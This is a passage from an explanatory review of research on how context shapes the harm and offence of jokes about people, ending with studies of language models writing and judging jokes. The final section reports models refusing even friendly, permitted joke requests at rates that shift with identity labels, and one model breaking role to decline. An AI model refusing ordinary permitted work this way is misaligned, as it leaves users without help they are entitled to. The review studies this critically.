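| Offensive | 3.35, 4.08 | No significant overall difference |
| Funny | 3.38, 2.92 | 3.76, 3.35 |

In both experiments, students who had recalled having power found the jokes funnier and less inappropriate. The writing task accounted for about 14 percent of the variation in inappropriateness ratings in the first experiment, but only 4 percent in the larger second one. It accounted for 5 percent of the variation in funniness ratings in the first and 4 percent in the second.

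The result for offence is less consistent, perhaps because the question changed. The first experiment asked students how offensive each joke was. The second asked how offensive it was for disabled people, for members of certain ethnic groups, and for men or women. Here, feeling powerful made a clear difference only to ratings of disability jokes. Students who felt powerful rated these jokes 4.39 for offensiveness to disabled people, while those who felt powerless rated them 4.94. Feeling powerful may change what people will tolerate more than what they think the target's group will mind. But the second experiment also used different jokes, so the change in wording may not explain the different result.

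In the second experiment, Knegtmans and colleagues also asked half the students to imagine telling the jokes themselves and the other half to imagine a stranger telling them. The imagined teller made no significant difference to how inappropriate, offensive or funny the jokes seemed.

The powerful students in this study found the jokes funnier. Kant and Norman mistakenly report that they found them less funny, and cite this as support for their prediction that powerful listeners will find other people's jokes bland. The actual result still fits the other half of their model, in which a joke too harsh for the clerk can amuse the mayor. The prediction about blandness remains untested, because Knegtmans and colleagues deliberately chose jokes that were more inappropriate than average and included no harmless ones.

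Remembering power is also very different from having it, so these experiments are weak evidence of how real mayors and clerks react. In the second experiment, the two groups' ratings of how powerful they felt differed by only 0.16 points on a four-point scale. Neither experiment included a neutral group, so it is unclear whether power makes people more tolerant or powerlessness makes them less tolerant.

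### Whether people like the target

People enjoy jokes about those they dislike. In the 1970s, Dolf Zillmann and Joanne Cantor found that college men who viewed feminists negatively enjoyed a joke disparaging feminists more than other men did. Rice tested whether the same holds for a named politician.

He recruited 194 Americans online and asked them to imagine being first-year students on a video call with a professor. Before getting to the syllabus, the professor showed two memes that mocked either Joe Biden, then president, or "Florida Man". Participants rated how amusing and how offensive the memes were, then said how much they liked and agreed with Biden and how likely they were to vote for him.

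Attitudes to Biden explained about 10 percent of the variation in amusement at the Biden memes. A person whose attitude was one standard deviation warmer was about a third of a standard deviation less amused. Attitudes to Biden didn't predict amusement at the Florida memes, and the difference between the two kinds of meme was statistically significant. This makes it unlikely that Biden's supporters simply enjoy memes less than other people do.

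The evidence on offence is less clear. People who liked Biden more were more offended by the memes about him, and their attitudes explained about 16 percent of the variation in offence. But they were also somewhat more offended by the Florida memes, and the difference between the two associations was not statistically significant. They were also less likely to hold cavalier humor beliefs, roughly the view that a joke is just a joke. Some of their offence at the Biden memes may therefore reflect a lower tolerance for mockery in general rather than loyalty to him.

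The Biden memes were more offensive overall than the Florida ones, but this doesn't show that people object more when a joke names an individual. Students in a pilot test had already rated these particular Biden memes as more offensive. Isolating the effect of naming someone would require memes that are much more closely matched.

Politics also affects which kinds of wrongdoing people will laugh at. In *Where's your sense of humor?*, Buie, Ford and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with a total of 449 people. They used moral foundations theory, which separates concerns about individuals, such as harm and fairness, from concerns that bind groups together, such as loyalty and respect for authority. Liberals found memes that violated the individual concerns more offensive and less funny than conservatives did. Conservatives found memes that violated the binding concerns more offensive and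 less funny than liberals did. Overall, conservatives were more lenient, which Buie and colleagues attribute to conservatives' stronger cavalier humor beliefs.

If this applies to Pettifer, a joke that dwells on her pain might bother liberals more than conservatives. If she had fallen at a war memorial service, a joke about the fall might bother conservatives more. An average offence rating for the whole town could hide both reactions.

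### How everyone else reacts

Rice also varied the size of the audience. Some participants imagined the professor showing the memes to more than a hundred students, and others imagined a private appointment. He expected a larger audience to strengthen people's reactions, because the mockery could influence more people. Audience size made no detectable difference to amusement or offence. However, participants only imagined the audience and never saw how the other students reacted.

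An audience's reactions may matter more than its size. Argüello Gutiérrez, Carretero-Dios and colleagues (2018), in *It's funny if the group says so*, gave 195 people either neutral jokes or jokes that disparaged a group they belonged to. Participants also learned that their group either approved or disapproved of such humor. When the group disapproved, people rated the two kinds of joke differently. When it approved, the ratings did not differ significantly.

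Participants who read the disparaging jokes under an approving norm found them funnier. The approval also made participants more willing to accept the stereotypes in the jokes as realistic descriptions of their own group, which is a possible harm.

Researchers writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describe a similar result with an online clip. Participants who thought other users had found the clip funny tended to praise it as entertainment in their comments. The researchers concluded that people are less likely to see disparaging humor as prejudice when nobody else seems offended. If the first ten replies to the rival's post about Pettifer are laughing faces, the eleventh person may judge it more kindly than they would have alone. People's private ratings could therefore differ from the verdicts they reach in a group chat.

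The setting can also suggest what is acceptable. Kant and Norman cite a 2013 study by Jared Gray and Thomas Ford in which people interpreted sexist jokes differently depending on whether the setting was a comedy club or a workplace.

### Culture and taste

Cao and colleagues found in four studies that Chinese participants prefer jokes about strangers. In the first, 419 Chinese students read about a pianist who looks at a half-empty hall and says he is amazed that everyone has bought extra seats. They rated the joke 3.96 out of 7 when they imagined the pianist as a stranger and 3.48 when they imagined him as a relative or close friend. Each student rated both versions, which could have made the study's purpose obvious, but the result was almost the same when the researchers used only each student's first answer. The students were also more willing to share the joke if it was about a stranger.

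The largest comparison between countries had 229 Chinese and 250 American students rate eight jokes. Making the main character a stranger raised the Chinese students' average rating from 3.90 to 4.31, a context shift of +0.41. The American students' shift was −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Cao and colleagues explain the difference by how closely people identify with their families and friends. When a relative's loss of face is also one's own, a joke about that relative is a threat. In their final study, Chinese students wrote about either their similarities to people close to them or their differences, then made up titles for a joke. Only those who had written about similarities produced funnier titles when the joke was about a fictional man than when it was about their grandfather. This supports the explanation, but the brief writing task is another kind of priming, so the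 result needs to be replicated.

Benign violation theory ordinarily predicts that mild mishaps are funnier when they happen to friends, but the Chinese students showed the opposite, even though the jokes were fairly gentle. Cao and colleagues can reconcile this with the theory if even a gentle joke about a relative feels serious. In that case, researchers cannot use severity ratings from one culture to predict reactions in another.

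People within one country also differ in what they can comfortably watch. In *Why aren’t you laughing?*, a 2025 study from Hungary, Basler, Potó and colleagues measured the anxiety of 275 people before and after they watched cartoon clips. The light clips came from *Zootopia* and *SpongeBob SquarePants*, and the dark ones from *Family Guy*, *The Simpsons* and *South Park*. The researchers had already sorted participants into four groups by how much light and dark humor each person uses.

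Anxiety rose after the dark clips among the 40 people who mainly use light humor and the 88 who use little humor of either kind. It did not change significantly among the 46 who mainly use dark humor, and the 101 who use plenty of both were no more anxious after the dark clips than at the start. Differences between the groups in how their anxiety changed accounted for about 3 percent of the variation, a small effect.

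The questionnaire asked what kinds of humor people use, not what they like to watch, so results like these don't establish that dark humor upsets those who dislike it. People often interpret them that way, and it is a reasonable guess. The study also measured anxiety rather than offence, and its jokes did not target real people.

### From groups to one person

Rice's Biden memes are the only material in these experiments that clearly mocks a named, living individual. Thai and colleagues used jokes about groups, as did Knegtmans and colleagues. Betz and DiDonato used an individual boss and employee, but only as examples of their roles. Cao and colleagues' participants chose which friend or relative to picture.

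Attitudes toward the target probably affect amusement in the same way for groups and individuals. Zillmann and Cantor found the effect with feminists, and Rice found it with Biden. But Biden is an extreme case because almost every American already had an opinion of him, whereas most people who see a clip of Pettifer will have no prior opinion.

The evidence on group membership is much harder to apply to jokes about one person. When the target is Pettifer alone, the nearest equivalent to a joke by a group member is one she tells about herself, and none of these experiments tested self-mockery. Another woman on the council shares her gender and her job but may also want Pettifer's seat, and listeners who know this have no reason to assume that she means well. A friend may belong to none of Pettifer's groups and still have her permission to joke about her.

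Politicians may also need separate treatment. *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice* reports two studies from Chile. Residents of Santiago thought prejudice against politicians was completely acceptable, while attitudes to prejudice against gay men were changing. Jokes disparaging gay men made prejudice against them seem more acceptable. The researchers expected this effect specifically for groups whose standing is changing, so their results don't show that a joke about a politician would make people treat politicians worse, and a joke about a gay politician could follow either pattern.

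The studies also provide little evidence about how the variables combine. A joke about Pettifer might come from a close friend who is also her boss, and no experiment here shows whether the friendship would matter more than the rank. The evidence ratings below reflect how well the research supports the direction of each effect, not its size.

| Variable | Direction of effect | Strength of evidence |
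|---|---|---|
| Psychological distance from the event | Severe events become funnier and mild ones less funny | Moderate: several small experiments agree, but no direct replication is on record |
| Teller belongs to the mocked group | The joke seems funnier, less offensive and more acceptable | Fairly strong for groups (Thai and colleagues); untested for named individuals |
| Teller punches down | The teller seems less competent and less trustworthy | Moderate: two experiments agree (Betz and DiDonato), but they measured impressions of the teller, not harm to the target |
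| Listener feels powerful | The joke seems funnier and less inappropriate; the effect on offence is unclear | Weak to moderate: two student samples recalled power rather than holding it (Knegtmans and colleagues) |
| Listener likes the target | The joke is less amusing and probably more offensive | Fairly strong for amusement, including at a named person (Rice); weaker for offence |
| Listener's politics | Liberals and conservatives object to different moral violations | Moderate: two experiments (Buie and colleagues) |
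| Other people approve | Disparaging jokes seem funnier or less like prejudice | Moderate for groups (Argüello Gutiérrez and colleagues; SPSP) |
| Size of the audience | No detectable effect | Weak: one study with an imaginary audience (Rice) |
| Culture | Chinese participants prefer jokes about strangers; Americans show little difference | Fairly strong for students and gentle jokes (Cao and colleagues) |
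| Taste in humor | Dark clips raise anxiety in people who rarely use dark humor | Weak for jokes about real people: one study with cartoons (Basler and colleagues) |

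## Does the person mocked see the same joke as onlookers do?

Nearly all the ratings in the experiments on distance, tellers and audiences came from onlookers. Researchers who study teasing more often ask the person mocked, because people usually tease someone to their face and the target can say how it came across. They have found a clear gap between how targets and tellers see the teasing. A similar gap between targets and onlookers is less certain.

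### One tease, two ratings

In *Intentions in Teasing* (2006), Kruger, Gordon and Kuban studied 35 pairs of roommates at the University of Illinois. In each pair, one randomly chosen roommate wrote down an occasion when they had teased the other. The two then separately rated the tease from 1 to 11 for how humorous, light-hearted, mean, hurtful and annoying it was. The researchers reversed the last three scores and averaged all five, so a higher average means a kinder view of the tease.

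Targets rated the teases less favorably than teasers did, averaging 6.82 against 7.77. The correlation between their ratings was 0.55, so roommates broadly agreed on which teases were worse. Correlation alone would miss this kind of difference between a judge and targets. If a judge rated every tease one point more favorably than its target did, the correlation would be 1, but the judge would still underestimate how bad every tease seemed to its target.

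The teasers had picked the teases and may have avoided their cruelest ones, so Kruger and colleagues asked 35 couples to rate four teases each, half recalled by the teaser and half by the target. The gap between teasers and targets appeared whichever of them had recalled the tease. In a third study, 87 students each described a time when they had teased a friend or relative or had been teased by one.

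| Who rated the teases | Teasers | Targets | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roommates | 7.77 | 6.82 | 0.95 |
| Couples, man teasing woman | 8.23 | 7.97 | 0.26 |
| Couples, woman teasing man | 8.27 | 7.71 | 0.56 |
| Friends and family | 8.49 | 6.53 | 1.96 |

The rows are only roughly comparable. The averages for couples, friends and family cover two questions, how humorous and how light-hearted the tease was. In the last row, the teasers and targets also described different incidents, and people may remember being hurt more readily than hurting someone. Even so, the targets' averages are all above the midpoint of 6, so most of these teases did not go very badly.

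In the study of friends and family, two coders who didn't know the hypothesis rated how mean each tease was. Targets thought worse of the teases that coders rated as meaner, while teasers thought better of them. Kruger and colleagues call this result paradoxical and say it needs repeating. If it holds up, a teller's high opinion of a joke is no evidence that the joke was harmless.

The gap also varied by topic. It was 3.19 points for teases about appearance, 2.77 for romance or sex, and only 0.69 for behavior. The researchers had not predicted this pattern, and some averages come from as few as five people. If the pattern holds, Councillor Pettifer's friends may underestimate the hurt more when they joke about how she looked on the floor than when they joke about her stepping off the stage.

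### Why "just kidding" often fails

Kruger and colleagues propose two reasons for the gap. The first is that teasers know they mean well and overestimate how obvious this is. In a 2001 review of research on teasing, Dacher Keltner and colleagues define a tease as a deliberate provocation with playful signs that it isn't entirely serious. A smile, a laugh or an exaggerated tone of voice can make a tease friendly, but people often misread such signs.

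The other reason is that targets give good intentions less weight, even when they recognize them. In an earlier study by Kruger and Thomas Gilovich, people held a hand in painfully cold water for charity, raising more money the longer they lasted. They judged their own altruism largely by how long they had meant to last, while observers judged it by how long they actually did. Teasers similarly gave themselves credit for meaning well. Among friends and family, teasers rated how much it mattered that they were kidding at 9.31 out of 11, while targets rated it at 6.31.

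The evidence is stronger for the first reason. In the study of couples, partners who disagreed more about the teaser's intentions also disagreed more about the tease, but disagreement about how much intentions matter was not linked to disagreement about the tease. Among friends and family, both kinds of disagreement helped explain the gap. These are correlations, though, and someone who disliked a tease for another reason might decide afterwards that the teaser meant harm.

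Two further experiments varied either what people knew about a teaser's intentions or the intentions themselves. In one, 315 students described a tease they had made, and half also explained what they had meant by it. Another 315 students each read one of these accounts and rated the tease. Without an explanation, teasers rated the tease 7.61 on average and readers rated it 6.61. With one, the averages were 7.52 and 6.79, so the explanation narrowed the gap by about a quarter, a reduction on the edge of statistical significance. The explanations made only a small difference to how well-meaning the teasers seemed, perhaps because readers did not entirely believe them.

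The other experiment put 171 students into groups of three strangers. After a ten-minute interview in which everyone answered questions about themselves, one student wrote a teasing description of another. The experimenter had told some teasers to rib the person playfully, as they would someone they liked, and others to bring the person "down a peg". The teaser, the target and the third student, a neutral observer, all rated the description on a scale from 0 to 5.

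When teasers meant well, targets rated the descriptions about the same as the teasers did (2.45 versus 2.56, a difference small enough to be chance). When teasers meant to be unkind, targets rated the descriptions higher than the teasers did (1.81 versus 1.39), so they missed some of the malice, just as other targets had missed good intentions.

Kruger and colleagues accept that self-flattery by teasers may contribute to the gap, but argue that it can't explain this reversal, in which unkind teasers judged themselves more harshly than their targets did. This only partly answers the objection that teasers simply flatter themselves, because the unkind teasers were following instructions and had less to excuse. A rival who mocks Pettifer on his own initiative has more reason to insist that he was only joking.

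### Whose side is the onlooker on?

The neutral observers in the last experiment are the closest this research comes to an outside judge. Their ratings did not differ significantly from the targets' in either the kind or the unkind condition, but they did differ from the teasers' in the unkind condition. This counts against the idea that only the target can tell how a joke comes across, and suggests that if anyone misjudged the teasing, it was the teaser.

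The study does not show that onlookers can speak for targets in general. With only about 26 groups in each condition, it could have missed a moderate difference between observers and targets. The target and the observer had also met the teaser at the same time and read the same page, so neither had important information that the other lacked. They rated how hurtful the description was, not how hurt the target felt.

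Real targets usually know more than onlookers. In *That's not funny* (1996), people who had been teased reported using four kinds of cue to work out what the teaser meant: background knowledge, the context, the teaser's voice and manner, and something about themselves. They usually decided the teaser was joking, and were more likely to respond well when they did. The cue about themselves seemed to most influence how their reading of the teaser's intent affected their response.

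An onlooker may know the context and hear the tone of voice, but often only the two people involved have the background knowledge, and the target may never have told anyone the other relevant facts. Suppose Pettifer fell because of an illness that she has not yet announced. Her colleagues would think a joke about the fall was about a clumsy moment, while she would hear a joke about her first symptom. Even if they rated it carefully and honestly, they could miss why it hurt her.

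People who judge a joke the same way may still be affected by it differently. Weber, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2025) cite research from 2020 in which men and women both recognized humor as sexist but differed in how threatening they found it. Asking only whether the humor was sexist would have missed this difference.

The laboratory observers also made their ratings alone, with nobody laughing. In *No laughing matter* (Hammoudi, 2025), the humor scholar Paul Lewis says that humor in bullying can make onlookers less likely to object to cruelty. That fits the finding that people judge disparaging jokes less harshly when others seem to approve.

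### Damage that onlookers do not notice

A target can at least report hurt, but damage to her reputation can escape her and the onlookers alike.

In Jazaieri and Rucker's experiments on satire, viewers found parodies of well-known men no more critical than straightforward videos, yet the parodies did more damage to the men's reputations. A judge who relied on those ratings of criticism would not have predicted the extra damage.

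The extra damage was small. *Satire "sharpens the blade" of criticism* (Young, 2025) describes the reputations as "slightly worse". But Jazaieri and Rucker found the same pattern in later experiments, including one about a famous woman, which makes it fairly convincing that satire harms reputations more, at least compared with direct criticism. A slight loss of respect from each viewer may not matter much to a celebrity, but it could decide a close vote on who chairs Pettifer's committee.

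Jazaieri and Rucker think that satire does more damage than criticism because it dehumanizes people, turning them into caricatures who seem to have less of a mind. They asked 185 people who had seen either a satirical or a critical headline about the soccer manager José Mourinho whether he could act intentionally, think in complex ways and feel emotions. Kellogg Insight reports that those who had seen the satirical headline thought him less capable of these things. Their answers partly explained the difference in his reputation between the two groups.

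This is suggestive, but people who have just formed a low opinion of someone may rate him lower on any flattering question. The researchers also analyzed 10,455 public comments on the videos, using software to count words associated with having a human mind, and found fewer of them under the satirical videos. But the software doesn't check whom the words describe. In one high-scoring comment, under a critical video about Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, the most obviously mental word, "think", is an instruction to other commenters. People who comment on comedy may also devote more of their words to the comedian.

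The experiments on imagined contact are better evidence. Picturing a pleasant meeting with a satirized businessman removed the extra damage to his reputation. When Jazaieri and Rucker repeated this with another celebrity, it also made that person seem more human. But picturing a friendly meeting could make people like someone more, which could raise their ratings of both the person's reputation and humanity.

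Pettifer might also find it hard to reply. Jazaieri and Rucker worry that satire leaves its targets less able to defend themselves than direct criticism does. Pettifer could dispute the rival's claim if he simply said she was unfit for office, but if she disputes the joke about her wrist, she may look as if she can't take a joke.

The evidence about politicians is mixed. Kellogg Insight describes a study in which people who watched political comedy thought better of the US Congress than people who watched ordinary political news. In another study, Tina Fey's impersonation of Sarah Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president in 2008, lowered approval of Palin. These results may be compatible, since Congress is an institution and Palin was one recognizable person. Much also depends on what the comedy is compared with, because news coverage can itself be quite damaging to Congress.

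*Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* likewise reports that earlier research is inconclusive on whether such humor changes attitudes, with some studies finding no effect. It also cites evidence that people are less inclined to argue with humorous criticism of a political party. That could make a joke more persuasive than a speech, but only if people take some criticism from it. Someone who already has a firm opinion of a politician may just enjoy the joke or ignore it.

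### Can a joke harm people it doesn't mention?

A joke about one person can also affect others in that person's group. Woodzicka and Ford, in *A Framework for Thinking about the (not-so-funny) Effects of Sexist Humor*, separate direct effects from indirect ones. Sexist humor may directly distress women who hear it. It may also make men more tolerant of sexism, which could harm women who never hear the joke.

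The main account of the indirect effect is prejudiced norm theory, which Thomas Ford and Mark Ferguson introduced in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (2004). According to the theory, someone who tells a joke invites listeners to stop being serious. Listeners who accept don't examine what the joke implies about the group it mocks. They also take its success as a sign that people around them tolerate discrimination against that group. Those who were already prejudiced then feel freer to show it. Ford and Ferguson do not expect a joke to create prejudice in people who had none.

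This theory implies that offence ratings could be lowest where this kind of harm is greatest. Listeners who take offence do not go along with the prejudice, and by objecting they show everyone else that it is not welcome. The joke should therefore do the most damage when the whole room finds it funny.

In The Conversation's *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*, Ford writes that men high in hostile sexism were more tolerant of gender harassment at work after encountering sexist jokes than after neutral ones. In another experiment, such men recommended larger cuts to a women's organization's funding at their university after watching sexist comedy. In-Mind's *It's just a joke, right?* describes the effects in this research as statistically significant but generally small.

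The Chilean studies of jokes about gay men and politicians are also based on this theory. In another study, jokes mocking Muslims made prejudice seem more acceptable, but jokes mocking terrorists did not. Ford and others attribute the difference to whether society has settled how people may treat the group. If everyone already feels free to despise terrorists, a joke doesn't make despising them any more acceptable.

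The same applies to politicians, so the theory predicts that a joke about Pettifer's job would have little effect. If the rival adds that women shouldn't be allowed on stages, the joke could make men who are hostile to women more willing to dismiss other women on the council, though the experiments used jokes about women in general.

### A failed replication

In 2013, Manuela Thomae and Tendayi Viki reported that, among men high in hostile sexism, those who had read mostly sexist jokes gave themselves a higher likelihood of committing rape than those who had read mostly neutral ones. Each of the 107 men in the experiment read five jokes, four of one kind and one of the other. They then imagined themselves as the man in several date-rape scenarios and said whether they would have behaved as he did.

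Thomae herself helped repeat this experiment twice. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, registered their plans in advance and analyzed answers from 530 men recruited online. The key measure is the interaction, which shows whether the jokes had a stronger effect on men with more hostile attitudes. It was positive in the original study (+0.09) but negative in both replications (−0.12 and −0.04).

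McLatchie and Thomae also calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. It was 0.04 for the three studies together, so the results were about 25 times more probable if hostile attitudes made no difference to the jokes' effect than if they increased it. The original evidence was already weak, since its two key results only just reached statistical significance.

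The replications also have flaws. They did not check whether participants were paying attention, and some men who were invited to add a joke pasted in irrelevant text, though excluding the men who gave incoherent answers barely changed the results. A more serious problem is that participants found the supposedly neutral jokes fairly sexist too. In the second replication, they rated these jokes 3.10 out of 7 for sexism, compared with 3.83 for the sexist set. Two sets of jokes that seem so similar are unlikely to have very different effects.

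It is still reasonable to stop citing the 2013 result as evidence that jokes make men more willing to rape. The replications provide much weaker evidence about the rest of prejudiced norm theory, because neither measured tolerance of harassment or support for funding cuts. McLatchie and Thomae make the same distinction. But the findings on those two outcomes come from the same line of research, and they need large, preregistered replications before anyone relies on them.

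A 2017 study found that sexist jokes raised men's scores on this measure more when a woman told them. This would mean that a joke could cause less offence but more harm, since people usually forgive jokes about a group when a member of that group tells them. But the study used the same kind of self-report as the one that failed to replicate, so its evidence is too weak to rely on.

### What could a judge infer?

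An outside judge who sees the Pettifer joke and knows the setting can make some reasonable predictions. The woman it mocks will probably like it less than the teller does, and the teller's assurance that it was only a joke shouldn't change that prediction much. The joke will probably lower her standing slightly among strangers, even those who find it mild. If it also belittles women, it might encourage people who already hold women in contempt, although the evidence for this is weaker.

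These predictions are about typical cases, so a judge who is right about most people in Pettifer's position can still be wrong about her. Whether she is hurt depends partly on her history with the teller and on things she has told nobody. Asking her would help, but targets have reasons to hide hurt, especially among friends who expect them to laugh. Her answer in private some days later would be better evidence than her expression at the time.

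The person mocked can't report damage to her reputation that she hasn't noticed. A judge could look for it by comparing the opinions of her held by people who have seen the joke with those of similar people who haven't. It is even harder to establish that the joke led people to treat her worse. If a committee later passes her over, the joke may be the reason, but so may her voting record, and the members may not know which it was.

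## Do language models respond to context as people do?

People judge the Pettifer joke partly by who tells it, who hears it and how they get along. Researchers can check whether a language model also uses such facts by keeping the joke the same, changing one of them and measuring the context shift in the model's answers. A large shift doesn't necessarily mean that the model judges well, because a model that became stricter whenever a prompt mentioned race would also shift a lot.

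In the most detailed experiment of this kind on jokes, Kim and colleagues changed only the identities of the people involved. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-Reasoner, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4 to write jokes, infer what a teller meant, and reply to a joke as a listener would.

### Asking for the joke

For the writing task, the researchers prepared 80 requests with blanks for the teller and the target. Half were openly hostile, such as a request for a joke that attacks someone for being lazy, and half were friendly, such as a request for a lighthearted joke about someone's hairstyle. They filled in the blanks with 121 pairings of 33 identities, including wealthy and poor, Black and White, and lawyer and janitor.

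If R(A→B) is the share of requests that a model refuses when teller A jokes about target B, the asymmetric refusal rate is

|R(A→B) − R(B→A)|.

The models other than Grok refused, on average, 47 percent of requests for a lawyer's joke about a janitor and 20 percent of requests for a janitor's joke about a lawyer, an asymmetry of 27 percentage points. The asymmetry would be about zero for a model that ignored identities or one that refused every request.

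The table shows the asymmetry for five other pairs. Every model refused more often when the first group mocked the second, except on body size, where Grok refused equally often in both directions.

| Pair | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy, poor | 67.5 | 58.8 | 61.3 | 27.5 | 3.8 |
| Able-bodied, physically disabled | 50.0 | 47.5 | 63.8 | 48.8 | 10.0 |
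| White, Black | 16.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 33.8 | 25.0 |
| Male, female | 32.5 | 25.0 | 38.8 | 21.3 | 6.3 |
| Skinny, fat | 27.5 | 43.8 | 36.3 | 21.3 | 0.0 |

The models also refused in different ways. When GPT-4o turned down a White person's joke about a Black person, it refused outright 62.7 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a Black person's joke about a White person. In the second case, it more often offered a different joke.

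Kim and colleagues summarize these results by saying that models refuse jokes told by privileged speakers up to 67.5 percent more often. This makes it sound as if the models are reacting to the teller, but swapping two identities changes the target as well. Another of their measures, the speaker effect, helps to separate the two. It is the change in refusals when a request names a teller instead of leaving the teller out:

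S(A→B) = R(A→B) − R(B).

Rearranging this splits any difference in refusals into two parts:

R(A→B) − R(B→A) = [R(B) − R(A)] + [S(A→B) − S(B→A)].

The first bracketed term is how much more the model protects one target than the other, whoever is joking. The rest depends on the teller. Naming a janitor as the teller lowered refusals of jokes about lawyers by about 12 points, averaged over the same four models. Naming a lawyer as the teller of jokes about janitors made no significant difference for any model. So about 12 of the 27 points come from the models refusing jokes about lawyers less often when a janitor tells them, and most of the rest probably comes from protecting janitors as targets.

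For the wealthy and the poor, naming the teller made no significant difference in either direction. Each rate is based on only 80 requests, so the experiment could have missed changes of around 15 points. Even two such changes would leave more than half of Claude's 67.5-point gap unexplained. That gap, the largest in the study, therefore seems to show mainly that Claude avoided jokes about poor people, whoever was telling them.

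### Is the difference unfair?

Kim and colleagues call these asymmetries unfair under counterfactual fairness, the principle that changing only a sensitive attribute, such as someone's race, should not change a model's output. They argue that the models rely on identity labels instead of evidence of harm. In their view, a model should refuse a malicious joke whether a gay person is attacking straight people or the reverse, and should not refuse a friendly joke in either case. They add that leniency can itself stereotype some groups by treating them as too weak to hurt anyone.

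People judge punching down more harshly than punching up. A model that treated a lawyer's joke about janitors exactly like a janitor's joke about lawyers would miss a difference that most people notice. Kim and colleagues partly accept this, saying that identical treatment is not the goal when a model infers intentions or predicts reactions, because the same words can mean different things depending on who says them to whom.

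These positions are compatible if a model can recognize that one joke is more harmful than another and still be right to write both or refuse both. Suppose the lawyer's joke would do 6 units of harm and the janitor's 4. A model that refuses anything above 5 will write only the janitor's joke, while a model that refuses anything above 3 will write neither. Punching down can justify different refusal rates for borderline jokes, but not for vicious ones or for gentle remarks about hairstyles. The published refusal rates combine hostile and friendly requests, so they don't show how much of the difference is justified.

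### What did the teller mean?

To study intentions, Kim and colleagues put finished jokes into a sentence in which one kind of person tells the joke to another. They scored the model's judgments of the teller's intent as −1 for benign, 0 for uncertain and +1 for malicious. They then averaged the scores and subtracted the average obtained with the teller and listener swapped. A difference of zero means the swap didn't change the average, and the largest possible difference is 2.

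The first test used 400 jokes that mention no identity. The models called these jokes malicious 46.2 percent of the time when an able-bodied person told them to a physically disabled person, and 21.4 percent of the time when the roles were reversed, a score difference of 0.50. They also read the same jokes as self-defeating 27.5 percent of the time when a poor person told them to a wealthy one, compared with 14.4 percent in reverse. None of the jokes was about money, so the label "poor" apparently led the models to read ordinary jokes as self-mockery.

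Punching down might still explain part of the result for disability. A quarter of the 400 jokes were aggressive, and an insult addressed to "you" targets the listener.

That defense doesn't work for jokes about a group neither person belongs to. When a White person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, the models judged the intent malicious 73.1 percent of the time. When the Black person told the White person the same joke, the figure was 44.3 percent. This is the clearest error in the study, because the joke doesn't mock the listener in either case and neither teller is joking about their own group.

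There is little evidence for defending the gap on the grounds that a White teller is punching down at Chinese people and a Black teller is not. No human ratings of these jokes exist to test that argument. In the nearest experiment, by Thai and colleagues, people found it less acceptable for a Black man to joke about Asian people than for an Asian man to do so, even though both belonged to minorities. Even if the teller's race should matter somewhat, a gap of nearly 29 points is a lot to base on two labels. The prompt contained nothing about the teller's views, the teller's tone of voice or how well the two people knew each other.

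Given so little information, "uncertain" would often have been the best answer, but the models rarely chose it. This may be partly because the prompt allowed only two words and no explanation. Kim and colleagues also used "unsure" and "undecided" for this option, so the particular word is unlikely to be the reason.

They also report that swapping identities had 1.7 to 4 times as much effect on these jokes as on the jokes without identities, and conclude that mentioning any identity makes models more sensitive to the teller's privilege. This comparison is weaker because all the jokes about unrelated groups belittle someone, while most of the jokes without identities are gentle. Models may rarely call a gentle joke malicious, whoever tells it, so swapping identities would have less effect.

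### Friends, bosses and subordinates

In the remaining task, the model played the listener and wrote a reply to the joke. GPT-4o rated how well the listener took the joke, from 1 for complete rejection to 5 for a fully positive reaction. The prompt described the two people as friends at dinner or as a boss and a subordinate at lunch, or gave no relationship. The table shows ratings averaged over all five models. "Privileged" and "marginalized" are the researchers' labels for groups such as rich and poor people.

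| Relationship | Privileged teller, marginalized listener | Marginalized teller, privileged listener |
|---|---|---|
| Friends | 3.41 | 3.99 |
| Boss tells subordinate | 3.17 | 3.69 |
| Subordinate tells boss | 2.67 | 3.25 |

Privileged tellers got a worse reception in every relationship. But changing the relationship from friends to a subordinate addressing a boss lowered the rating by 0.74 points for both kinds of teller, more than the overall gap of 0.58 points between them. So the models were responding to the relationship as well as to identity words.

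The leniency between friends fits what people say about joking relationships. The results for bosses are harder to interpret. People are more likely to see a sexist joke as harassment when it comes from a manager than from a coworker, yet the models' imagined listeners were kinder to bosses than to subordinates. The models could be wrong about power, or they could be making a realistic prediction, because an employee who hates the boss's joke may laugh anyway, while a boss can safely look annoyed. If so, the models are predicting what listeners will show rather than what they will feel, and their answers would be a poor guide to whether a joke hurts.

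Some replies may be the model's own refusals rather than predictions of how a listener would react. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the model dropped its role and declined to continue. GPT-4o treated this as a listener rejecting the joke and gave the reply 4 out of 5 for staying in character. If this happened often, some of the lowest ratings reflect the model's own caution, which might help explain why Claude's listeners averaged only about 2 out of 5.

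### Nobody asked people the same questions

GPT-4o may also be an unreliable judge, since it rated its own replies along with other models'. The researchers compared its judgments with people's. For refusals, it agreed with a human annotator on 97 percent of 1,540 responses, so those counts are probably sound. For the listeners' replies, human annotators found an asymmetry in the same direction in a sample of 400, but the gap was 0.78 points in their ratings and 1.16 in GPT-4o's, so GPT-4o apparently exaggerated the difference by about half.

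These annotators rated the models' replies, not the jokes. Nobody asked people to judge the same jokes with the identities swapped, so none of the tasks has a human baseline. People might also call the joke about Chinese people malicious more often when a White person tells it, but we don't know how much more often. The experiments therefore show that the models respond to identities, but not whether they respond too much.

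The models tested are also old. Kim and colleagues published the work at a leading language-technology conference in July 2026, but the version of GPT-4o dates from August 2024 and the Claude model from October 2024. Several of the models were small and inexpensive. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiments on models released in 2026.

It is hard to predict how newer models would respond to context. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) compared 22 models on moral dilemmas and found that context changed the judgments of newer OpenAI and Anthropic models less than those of their predecessors, but changed the judgments of newer openly available models, such as Llama and DeepSeek, more.

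### What other variables have researchers tested?

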